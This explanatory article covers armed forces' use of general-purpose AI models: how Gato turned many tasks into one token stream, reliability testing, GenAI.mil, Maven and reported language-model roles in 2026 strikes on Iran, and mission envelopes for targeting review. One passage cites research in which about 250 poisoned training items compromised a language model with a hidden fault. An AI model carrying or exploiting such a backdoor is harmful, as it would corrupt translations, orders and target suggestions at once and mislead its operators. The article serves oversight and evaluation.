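# Military Use of General-Purpose AI Models: Choosing Tasks, Dividing Work with Operators, and Testing What Is Safe

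## How one model comes to do many tasks

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many distinct tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The same model can summarise a report, translate a letter, write a computer program or propose a plan. Researchers also call it a foundation model, and they call the most capable current ones frontier models. Companies built most of these models for civilian customers. Since 2024 armed forces have moved them from office work into intelligence and combat planning. Anyone fielding one must decide which tasks it may do, how to divide the work between it and its operators (the people who give it work and can accept, correct or stop its output), and how much evidence of safety is enough.

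In an invented example, the staff of an army corps, a headquarters that directs several divisions and tens of thousands of soldiers, wants one model for eight tasks: summarising intelligence reports, translating captured documents, answering questions about regulations, writing small programs, drafting routine orders, forecasting fuel and ammunition needs, proposing courses of action (plans for the commander to choose from) and suggesting targets. The staff would like to buy one product and learn one interface. Whether one model is a sensible choice depends on what "general" means.

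### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

Not long ago the corps would have needed eight products, each a narrow AI system. Engineers build and test a narrow system for one task, such as finding vehicles in drone video. The image-recognition networks of the Pentagon's Project Maven, begun in 2017, are a well-known military example. Engineers train such a system on examples of its task, then count its errors on other examples of the same kind. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, contrasts narrow systems with foundation models, which learn broad patterns from data before users adapt them to particular jobs.

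Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that a foundation model can be moved to another domain at little cost. A model that helps with medical diagnosis could sort casualties on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence. Hickey, writing from OpenAI, worries about the effect on relations between states, since a rival cannot easily tell the civilian use from the military one. Within a headquarters, a clerk can ask the regulations assistant for a target list just by typing a different request, without an engineer changing anything, but the ease of switching tasks is no evidence that the model will do the new one well.

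### One stream of tokens

The first step in getting one model to do many tasks is to put their data into a common format. These models usually use a transformer, a network that takes in a sequence of tokens (small pieces of data, mostly in the form of whole numbers) and gives a probability for each possible next token. The same network can learn from any kind of data that can be written as such a sequence. Gato, a model from the AI company DeepMind, is the clearest historical example because *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how it was made.

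Gato cuts text into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, each with its own number. It cuts images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and takes them in reading order. Button presses in video games are already small whole numbers. Gato scales continuous quantities, such as the torque on a robot's joint, to lie between −1 and 1, divides that interval into 1,024 equal bins, and adds 32,000 to the bin's number. A scaled torque of 0.5, for example, falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. A conversation, a captioned photograph and a robot arm's movements all become sequences of items that one network can process. Gato's network has about 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

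Training pushed those parameters towards giving high probability to the token that actually came next. In symbols, training reduces

loss = − Σ m(l) · log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

where sₗ is the token at position l, p is the probability the network gave it in view of everything before it, and m(l) is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. So Gato learned to write and to act, but had no training in predicting what it would see next. The training set covered 604 tasks: 596 control tasks (games, simulated robots, one real robot arm) and eight collections of text and images. Most of the control data came from specialist programs that had each learned a single task or a small family of tasks. Gato learned by imitating them, which means that this early generalist depended on a large supply of narrow systems as teachers.

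Many tasks use the same arm and cameras but have different goals, so the observations alone may not show which task is intended. The researchers therefore began a quarter of the training sequences with part of a demonstration from the same task. When they used the trained model, they also gave it a demonstration first, as a prompt to select the task. The software then adds the first observation to the sequence, Gato produces an action token by token, and the software carries out the action and receives a new observation. Gato uses the same parameters for every task, whether the output is a caption or a torque.

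Current models still use a shared stream. *OmniGAIA*, a 2026 paper on agents that handle sound and images, describes a common approach in which developers map both into one token space inside a single language model. Training has changed more since Gato. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge and varied collection of text, code and pictures. To predict the next token well across all of it, the model has to learn grammar, facts, document formats and many patterns of reasoning. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but awkward to use, because it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

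In instruction training, developers train the base model further on requests paired with good answers, then reward outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that a computer can check. Users can then specify a task with a plain written request, instead of the recorded demonstration used with Gato. The corps staff can paste in a captured letter with the words "translate this", then a stack of reports with "summarise these", without any change to the model's parameters.

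Tools let a model do still more tasks. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out, for example by searching a database, doing a calculation or sending an email. The result is then added to the model's input as more tokens. This way, a model can look up today's fuel stocks even though they weren't in its training data. However, an error in the model's text can now lead to a wrong action, such as sending an incorrect email.

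### What Gato could do

Gato's results were uneven. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the score of a specialist system for each task, it scored above 50 on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari video games. When it used a real robot arm to stack blocks of shapes absent from its training, it succeeded 50.2% of the time on average, ranging from 24.5% to 76.5% depending on the set of shapes. A comparable system that did only this task succeeded 49% of the time. Gato's replies in conversation were often superficial or wrong.

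The figure of 604 also depends on how tasks are counted. Of the control tasks, 254 come from one simulated 3D environment. Someone who grouped tasks more broadly would get a much smaller number for the same model. A vendor's count of hundreds of "capabilities" may depend on similar choices.

Reed and colleagues also trained a network of Gato's size on Atari games alone, and it beat the average human in 44 games, compared with 23 for Gato. They had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot arm in real time, and they expected a larger model to narrow the gap. *Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026) gives some support to that expectation. Its developers tested one model separately on interpreting images and text, controlling a robot, and predicting the results of actions. On general reasoning, it matched or slightly exceeded the vision-language model they used as a baseline. Training a model for many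 tasks therefore need not lower its performance, though performance is not the only argument for purpose-built military models.

Current models can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, compared with Gato's 1,024, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

### Range, level and reliability

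People who call a model general often conflate its range, level and reliability. Range is the number of distinct tasks for which it produces usable output. Level is how good its output is on one of those tasks, measured against a stated standard. Reliability is whether it maintains that level across repeated runs, reworded requests and database failures.

Suppose the corps staff tests supply forecasts on 20 past weeks and repeats the forecast for each week five times, for 100 forecasts per system. All the numbers are invented.

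| System | Range: staff tasks it can do | Level: correct forecasts out of 100 | Reliability: weeks correct in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 of 8 | 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Model B | 8 of 8 | 80 | 6 or 7 of 20 |
| Narrow forecasting system | 1 of 8 | 90 | 18 of 20 |

Model A gets 16 weeks right every time and 4 weeks wrong every time. Model B has an 80% chance of being right on any run of any week, so its chance of getting a given week right five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The two models have the same range and level, and the last column can't be predicted from either figure. The system with the smallest range does best on the one task the staff tested.

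Model A's errors are also easier to work around than Model B's, which occur in different places each time. If Model A's four bad weeks all involve river crossings, for example, testers can find that pattern and the staff can forecast those weeks by hand.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For each task they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed, and then average over tasks. The score is 1 if every task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds in half its runs. Model B, over many runs, scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Model A scores 1 even though it fails a fifth of the time, because the score measures only repeatability, and the success rate is a separate figure.

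Consistency is one of their four parts of reliability. The others are robustness (whether performance holds up under rewording and broken tools), predictability (whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and safety (how bad the failures are). They keep safety out of the overall average because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have an excellent average. For systems that act on the world or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability, roughly whether the system can get back to a sound state after a failure and whether people can keep it under control.

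Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks involving web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 tasks in simulated airline customer service. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and asked the models how confident they were. Accuracy rose a great deal over those 24 months, but reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the browsing tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions. In a headquarters, sensitivity to wording probably matters more than tool failures, because every duty officer phrases things differently.

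The finding comes from two sets of civilian tasks, and stronger models have come out since, so it is limited evidence about staff work. It is still a good reason not to infer a model's reliability from its capability score. Capability also varies from task to task in ways that are hard to predict. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that GPT-5, the strongest general-purpose model in its comparison, struggled with cooperative games and with questions about three-dimensional space. Newer models may have closed those gaps, but a staff should expect others and should not expect to know in advance where they are.

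### When a new task is not new

General-purpose models are attractive because they may succeed at tasks nobody trained them for. Hickey's example is GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that could navigate a map and draw a picture in LaTeX, a typesetting language, without training for either. But it is hard to establish that a model had no training for a task when its training data include a large part of the public internet, which contains many route directions and LaTeX drawings.

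Developers try to remove test questions from training data, mostly by searching for matching wording. Such searches miss training items that have the same content as a test question in different words, which Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the whole post-training dataset of Olmo 3, an open model, for these items and then trained models on some of them. Scores rose even on held-back questions from the same test, but not on related tests. Training on items that only shared a topic with the test questions gave no such gain. At realistic rates of contamination, reworded duplicates raised scores about as much as exact copies, or more.

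A model may do very well on a planning exercise that the corps staff wrote only last month, because the exercise follows the pattern of dozens of published staff-college problems with different rivers and unit names. This success shows a real ability, which is useful if the war resembles those problems, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a different situation.

Transfer from old tasks to new ones is easier to study in Gato, because its makers knew exactly what was in the training data and kept four tasks out of it. A demonstration in the prompt was not enough to teach the model a new task, partly because so little of one fit into 1,024 tokens, so they trained it further on a limited number of examples. The broad pretraining helped on two of the four tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and a simulated assembly job. On a third, collecting apples in a 3D world, nearly all the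 benefit came from data from that same environment. On the fourth, a boxing game, a network trained from scratch seemed to do better; the researchers guessed that the game looked too different from the training data. Gato had also been trained to stack red objects on blue ones with a robot arm. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network without the earlier training. In these experiments, how well old tasks transferred to a new one depended heavily on how closely they resembled it.

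### Model, agent, deployed system

So far, "the model" has meant whatever the staff uses. That covers three levels, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the next. The model is the trained network, which turns input tokens into output tokens. An agent is a model connected to memory, tools and a control loop so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. The deployed system is the model or agents together with the data, interface, operators and organisation, as people use it in practice.

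A supply forecast can go wrong because of the model, the agent or the operator. The model may misread a table, or it may correctly read last week's table because the agent fetched the wrong one. Even if both work correctly, a tired operator with forty forecasts to review may approve one that rests on a mistyped unit strength. A better model fixes only the first of these errors. Rabanser and colleagues ran each model with only one set of surrounding software per test, and they acknowledge that different software could have given a different picture of its reliability.

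Testing, evaluation and the decision to field a model should also be kept distinct. Testing produces observations under stated conditions, such as 80 correct forecasts out of 100 for particular weeks and with particular wording. Evaluation judges those observations against criteria. The same result may be good enough for a first draft that a logistics officer reworks, but not for an order that goes straight to the depots. To field the model, someone with authority must accept the remaining risk for a particular purpose and answer for that decision. A test score is not enough to decide this, because it doesn't measure what the corps stands to gain or who would be harmed by an error. Rabanser and colleagues want reliability thresholds to inform such decisions, with stricter thresholds the more an agent does alone; an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant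 but still be unacceptable without supervision. They also warn against treating a good score as sufficient, since it could then be used to justify fielding too early.

### Which system, and for what

Arguments about "military AI" in general are hard to settle if evidence applies only to a particular system in a particular use. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that people should largely stop having them. They examine what could go wrong with each kind of system that armed forces use or may soon use. Face recognition can make errors that depend on how people look. That problem hardly arises with software that processes intercepted radio, but such software may mistake a harmless local expression for a threat. A program that predicts when aircraft need maintenance may have too little data on the worst failures, because the data are often lost with the aircraft.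 A valid criticism of one system may therefore be irrelevant to another, and a single rule for all of them risks being unworkable.

Wood and colleagues' argument holds even when the systems being compared all use language models. GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool, searches the department's huge collection of policy documents. They think it avoids many of the usual problems because it mostly finds texts and seldom writes them. They are much more critical of assistants that draft reports and emails, because these can fabricate information. They add that their survey covers systems more than the circumstances of use, and that it is rarely possible to judge whether a use is permissible from the system alone.

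General-purpose models complicate this advice. The corps's eight uses would each need their own evaluation, but all eight would rely on one model, and some faults lie in the model itself. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned items in the training data compromised a language model. A hidden fault like that could affect the translations, the orders and the target suggestions at the same time, and eight separate evaluations might each miss it. The staff therefore needs to examine the shared model as well as each of the eight uses.

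## What armed forces now use general-purpose models for

The US military already uses general-purpose models for much of what the invented corps staff wants, from answering questions about regulations to working through intelligence on possible targets. Most of the military's users of these models do office work. Far fewer work with systems that lead to strikes, and much of the evidence about what a language model does in those systems comes from anonymous officials and the company that builds the software.

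### Office work on GenAI.mil

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, offers commercial models to its about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors through a platform called GenAI.mil. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone to log in and make it part of their daily work. The launch was so sudden that people in one army office wondered whether the pop-up announcing it was a hacking attempt, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. The platform added ChatGPT from OpenAI and Grok from Elon Musk's AI company on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, until it and Claude's developer,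 Anthropic, fell out over terms of use.

The platform is for unclassified work only. Its models are cleared for Impact Level 5, a Pentagon security standard that covers sensitive but unclassified information. Navy guidance forbids users from entering personal or health data, Military Times reports, and neither Pentagon nor OpenAI officials intend to use these models for combat. The Pentagon is developing separate combat capabilities on classified networks.

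Most of the work is paperwork for personnel matters, logistics, contracts and travel. Staff also use the models to look things up. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee about agents that search federal law for legislative requirements and others that give guidance on the law of armed conflict. Looking up the law of armed conflict resembles other office work, but a wrong answer could do more harm than a mistake on a travel form. The Pentagon is also moving GAMECHANGER, the policy search tool that Wood and colleagues thought relatively safe, onto the platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

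One reported use is close to the invented corps's fifth task, drafting orders. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise set in Latin America. Military Times reports that nine writers finished it in six weeks, and that the department told Congress a much larger staff traditionally needs six to nine months. Those figures measure how fast the order was drafted, not how good it was. Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon research official, described a similar case to DefenseScoop in *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. A shorthanded team used GenAI.mil to write a report to Congress in about a week, which again measures only speed. The team called the report its best in five years, but that was its own judgment. Glassman doubted that anyone would find hard measures of such gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained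 when word processors replaced typewriters.

Usage figures need care because officials and reporters count different things. Glassman gave 1.2 million distinct users in April 2026. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported 1.7 million by July. In late September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said 1.7 million people had used the platform at all, and about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day," according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). So more than half the workforce has tried the platform, and about one in six uses it daily.

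Two published figures conflict with other reported numbers. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, gave 1.5 million daily users in June. "Daily" is probably a mistake, because a senior official had used the same number for the whole user base a few weeks earlier, as Smith (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*. The day after Harper's report, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed its headline figure to a top defence official. A weekly total can't exceed the number of people who have ever used the platform, so this figure conflicts with the total of 1.7 million. That total, unchanged since July, may have been out of date once ChatGPT had arrived, or the two officials may have been counting differently.

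The number of agents is uncertain for a similar reason. Glassman said in April that staff had built 100,000 of them in about two weeks, while Stanley told Congress in May that the platform had deployed over 60,000. Staff may build many agents that nobody uses. The totals also don't show how many agents are more than chatbots with saved instructions. Stanley also said that more than 30,000 people had received training, equal to about one in forty of the platform's 1.2 million users at the time.

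### How Maven grew from drone video

Targeting work runs on a different system. Project Maven began in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Stanley recalls analysts spending sixteen-hour days looking for tiny anomalies in the footage. The project's engineers thought computer vision, AI that finds and labels objects in images, could scan the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which specialises in combining data, replaced it.

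According to Stanley, the engineers were right about computer vision but found that it was not enough. Good detections helped little while analysts still had to move between eight unconnected screens and paste results into slides. The project therefore built the Maven Smart System, a single working environment around the detections. "Maven" can mean either the Pentagon programme or this platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains the distinction.

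Suppose the invented corps uses the platform to look for a rocket launcher. The platform first puts drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. CSIS reports that the version at US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Narrow computer-vision models, which developers trained on millions of labelled pictures, then search the images. According to Tom's Hardware in *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), the models draw a yellow box around a possible target and a blue outline around friendly forces and places that commanders have ruled out for strikes.

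An analyst checks the label on the launcher. A separate program then recommends aircraft or other weapons that could hit the launcher, and an operator compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator can order the strike and watch the result from the same screen, and none of these steps requires a language model.

### What the language model adds

Palantir connects language models to Maven through a software layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS describes what this makes possible, drawing on Palantir documents, public demonstrations and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

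Analysts can ask the model questions in ordinary language, including about documents they have just uploaded. The model can also search thousands of detections from the vision models for patterns over time, according to Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery. In the invented case, the vision models might detect the launcher in 30 separate images, and the language model might find that the launcher returns to the same wood every third night. Batir said language models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. A 2023 Palantir demonstration shows an analyst asking for courses of action and receiving several, though it illustrated features the company still planned to build at the time.

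The fourth use is administrative. US rules limit what intelligence can be shared with foreign partners, and checking those rules is slow. Maven has a portal for requests to share intelligence, with a policy library that runs on a language model. Users can also build their own assistants and small programs on top of the models.

Palantir's documents and Batir's account explain what the functions are for, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the functions work. An anonymous official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but CSIS does not explain how either number was calculated.

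Mazol put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, but did not say how many use it daily (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October, having already replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Officials told Terrill's outlet that the system processes about six million pages of text a day. Stanley's office is extending it to supply chains, readiness and budgets, so a growing share of its users probably do work unrelated to targeting.

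### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's effect comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many people regard it as the most efficient in US history.

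Data integration probably contributed a great deal to this hundredfold saving, although CSIS does not divide the gain between integration and AI, and no measured split is available. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that people used to spend 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. Stanley has said that the work once took eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections from one to the next by hand.

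As a rough illustration of Cukor's percentages, suppose 97% of the work of 2,000 people was collecting data, and a shared platform removed all of it. The remaining 3% would be enough work for 60 people, and other changes, including computer vision, would need to provide only a threefold improvement to reduce that to 20. The real split is surely different, because Cukor was speaking loosely about analysts in general, not the Iraq cell, and some of the time spent "getting the data" went into watching video, which computer vision now does. But if he was even roughly right, integration alone could account for most of the saving.

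Claude is very unlikely to have contributed, because Palantir announced only in November 2024 that the model was coming to classified networks. The figure also comes from comparing an exercise with a war.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has since made the larger claim that planning a day of 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. He said this in October 2026, as reported in Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Sankar was describing his own company's product, and his claim too covers the whole platform, not just the language model.

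### The language model in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days. Many news outlets described Claude in their headlines as playing a leading part in the strikes.

Officials have confirmed much less. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that his forces were using a variety of advanced AI tools to sift data and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot (TRT World, *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*). His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said the tools first screen incoming data and produce "points of interest", leaving analysts free for verification and harder analysis (Manson 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). He would not name the tools or their makers.

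In his May testimony, Stanley credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling the strikes, but he did not mention a language model in his account of the campaign. He also told Congress that the time needed for targeting had fallen from "days into seconds" and that the time needed to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. He presumably meant different stages of the work, but he defined neither, so the figures do not show how long anyone spent on a decision to strike.

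The evidence that Claude was used comes from press reports. People familiar with the operations told Manson, on condition of anonymity, that Claude was among the language models installed on Maven and had become central to the campaign. Three people familiar with Maven told The Washington Post that it helped with real-time targeting and with setting priorities, according to OODA Loop. The Decoder's summary of the Post's reporting says that the system, meaning Maven with Claude inside it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance.

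Other descriptions are inferences, some of them well informed. The Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using AI, so the experts interviewed for CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* described likely scenarios, such as playing through possible operations and working out which weapons would be most effective. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, calls Claude an additional "reasoning layer" within Maven. Her description fits what Palantir says its software can do, but it doesn't establish what Claude did for any particular strike.

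The evidence does not establish that "the language model chose the targets." A ranked list from Maven could depend on Claude's reading of intelligence reports, a vision model's detection, a simple scoring rule or an old database entry, and the press accounts do not distinguish between these. Defense One (2026) objected to such descriptions at the time because Claude is one part of a larger system. Commanders also had to approve the strikes, but their approval does not show that Claude made no difference. If Claude's output affected which sites an officer saw first, it could have influenced which ones the officer chose.

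The attack on a school in Minab shows how hard it is to assign a mistake to one part of the system. On the first day of the war, a US missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and killed 175 people, according to TRT World. It cites a New York Times report that officers had produced the coordinates from outdated intelligence. A partition had separated the school from a neighbouring military base in 2016, but military databases still listed the site as an active target, an error people could make without AI.

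According to Clubic, Bloomberg later reported that Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Sankar rejects that account and thinks human error was likely, but he defers to the final investigation report, which was still pending in October. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played any part. Even if Bloomberg is right, "Maven's AI" could mean the vision models, the language model or both.

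Sankar said in October that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models whose parameters anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He added that the change had no operational impact, as Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. What investigators learn about Claude's work in Iran may not apply to the models that replaced it.

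### Agent Network

In the uses of Maven described so far, an analyst usually starts the work by asking a question. Software would start it in Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on 25 June 2026. AI agents would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems for important developments and turn what they find into options for a commander "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Stanley's office leads the programme with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Palantir supplies the command-and-control software, and Lumbra, a smaller company, supplies the software that coordinates the agents.

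MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses involve military decision-making and "predictive targeting". The Department of Defense wants one common network of agents so that units do not each have to build their own.

The Pentagon states that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. But the agents can still influence those decisions by filtering what commanders see. Suppose the agents detect 40 developments overnight and present the corps commander with three options in the morning. The commander makes the decision, but the agents have already left out 37 of the developments (the numbers are invented). How much a commander can learn about the omitted material therefore matters as much as who makes the final decision, and the announcement does not cover it.

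It also doesn't say which models the agents use or give any test results, though the department promises rigorous testing and operational evaluation during development and fielding. The announcement is good evidence of what the Pentagon intends, but not that the agents work or that any commander has used one in combat.

### NATO and other countries

NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025 for its main military headquarters in Europe and declared it fully technically capable on 22 June 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026). Maven combines data from satellites, radar and other sensors to give commanders a picture of the battlefield. Officers at the headquarters may well use a language model too, but the purchase alone does not prove it, because much of Maven works without one.

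Germany and France have not adopted Palantir's Maven for their own forces, partly because they do not want to depend on an American company. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* reports that the head of Germany's military cyber command ruled out a purchase in April because he considered it unthinkable for a private firm's employees to have access to a national military database. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, replies that customers can operate Maven without Palantir staff and that neither the company nor the US government can switch it off remotely. France has developed its own service, Arcadia.

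Some well-known foreign cases of military AI are not clear examples of general-purpose models. Brennan notes that Israel has for years used systems called Gospel and Lavender to combine intelligence and recommend targets. A narrow program can also recommend targets. Ukraine received target coordinates from Maven in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware, two years before Claude was added to the platform. Stanley cited estimates that the Chinese state has invested $150–300 billion in the energy and computing infrastructure behind AI. These estimates give some indication of capacity, but not of how Chinese staffs use it.

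### Drones and robots

A general-purpose model could direct drones in two ways. It could steer a drone directly, much as Gato controlled a robot arm by producing torques. Or it could turn an instruction such as "search this valley" into separate jobs for several drones and leave the flying to narrower software. In the second arrangement, an error in interpreting the instruction could send every drone to the wrong valley, even if each flew perfectly.

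The US military is working on autonomous drones and considering general-purpose models for robots, but the statements cited here do not establish that such a model has directed a drone in combat. Stanley told Congress about Swarm Forge, a programme to develop semi-autonomous swarms, and about using computers to analyse combat footage, identify enemy equipment and coordinate large numbers of drones. He did not say what kind of model does the coordinating. CSIS reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said Gemini has advantages for robotics because of Google's access to video, but he was comparing different companies' models, not describing a robot in service. In Iran, the defence company Anduril's Lattice software combined sensor data and supported autonomous operations, according to Brennan, who describes it separately from Claude's role in Maven.

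## Deciding which tasks the model may do, and who decides

A narrow system's design largely determines what people can use it for, but a general-purpose model will attempt almost any task an operator types in. If the corps staff buys one for translation and sets no limits, it also acquires an untested tool for ranking targets. The staff therefore has to choose the model's tasks before it compares products or plans a test, because it can't test a model for every possible request.

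The Pentagon adopted a principle to this effect in 2020. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, repeats that the department's AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and that testing must cover those uses throughout the system's life.

### Writing a mission envelope

A mission envelope lists those uses in writing as tasks the system may do. For each task, it specifies the data, tools and conditions, and who has authority to approve it. Task names need to be narrow. "Intelligence support" could mean translating a letter or selecting bombing targets. "Translate captured documents into English for analysts who also receive the original" specifies the input, output and users, so an operator can tell when a request falls outside the task.

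The staff then sorts the tasks by how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person can check the output in the time available. Harm depends on how the output is used. A mistranslated place name may not matter in an archived letter, but it could be deadly if it leads to wrong coordinates on a strike list. An error can usually be reversed only for a limited time. A headquarters, for example, can withdraw a mistaken order only until the unit acts on it.

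Whether people can check the model's output depends partly on how much time qualified staff have. If the model produces *n* outputs a day and a proper check takes *t* minutes, checking them all takes *n* × *t* minutes of qualified people's time every day. A proper check compares the output with something else, such as the original report or last week's fuel records, because someone who only reads the output will miss errors that sound plausible.

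The corps's first attempt at sorting its eight tasks might look like this:

| Task | What a serious error could do | Can the staff reverse it? | Can a person check it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising intelligence reports | Hide a warning | Until someone acts on the summary | Only some, because omissions are slow to find |
| Translating captured documents | Mislead an analyst | Usually | Yes, if a linguist is free |
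| Answering questions about regulations | Lead someone to break a rule | Usually | Yes, by opening the rule |
| Writing small programs | Spread wrong numbers into other work | Usually, if the old data survive | Yes, with code review and tests |
| Drafting routine orders | Send a unit to the wrong place | Until the unit moves | Yes |
| Forecasting supply | Leave a unit without fuel | While its reserves last long enough | Yes |
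| Proposing courses of action | Commit the corps to a bad plan | Until forces are engaged | Partly, because a missing option is hard to see |
| Ranking targets for human review | Kill civilians or friendly troops | No | Only for a short list |

Even a seemingly harmless task like summarising can take more time to check than the staff have. Suppose 300 reports arrive each day and the model turns them into 30 summaries of ten reports each (the numbers here and in the next examples are invented). An analyst needs 50 minutes to read ten reports and compare them with the summary, so checking all 30 would take 25 hours. The section can spare 10 hours, enough for 12 summaries. Reading only the summaries would be quicker, but the analyst wouldn't notice if one left out a warning. The staff can still approve the task if they limit how the summaries are used. Analysts may use them to decide what to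 read first, but nobody may brief the commander from a summary without reading the reports behind it.

Supply forecasts are easier to check. A logistics officer needs three minutes to compare a unit's forecast with its recent consumption and planned movements, so 40 forecasts take two hours. The staff can reverse an error only if the unit's reserves last longer than resupply takes. If a unit has fuel for 72 hours and an extra convoy takes 36 hours to arrive, the staff has 36 hours to discover a shortfall. If the unit has fuel for only 24 hours, the convoy will arrive too late even if someone notices the mistake at once. The envelope can therefore allow the staff to rely on the model's forecast only for units whose reserves outlast the resupply time by at least a day, and require them to work out the others by hand.

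Nobody can reverse a target-ranking error after the weapon hits, so the staff has to find it beforehand. Suppose the model ranks 90 possible targets a day and an analyst needs 40 minutes to verify each one against independent sources. Verifying all 90 would take 60 hours, but five analysts working eight hours each have only 40, enough for 60 targets. The envelope should therefore cap the list at 60 targets a day.

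It should also set a minimum time for each check, because a rule that "a person approves every target" can be met with almost no checking. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that some Israeli soldiers reportedly had only 20 seconds to validate a target during the war against Hamas. At that pace, the corps's five analysts could approve 7,200 targets a day.

The cap also means that analysts check only the top 60 targets and never look at the other 30. The model may have ranked a rocket launcher that fires that evening among those 30. Analysts could check a few low-ranked targets at random each day to see how often this happens. Until someone has measured it, the corps commander approves the task for exercises only.

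The same sorting helps determine who should approve each task. A section head can approve translation for analysts who have the original text. Only the commander, with advice from a military lawyer, should approve target ranking, because the person who accepts a risk should be senior enough to answer for the harm.

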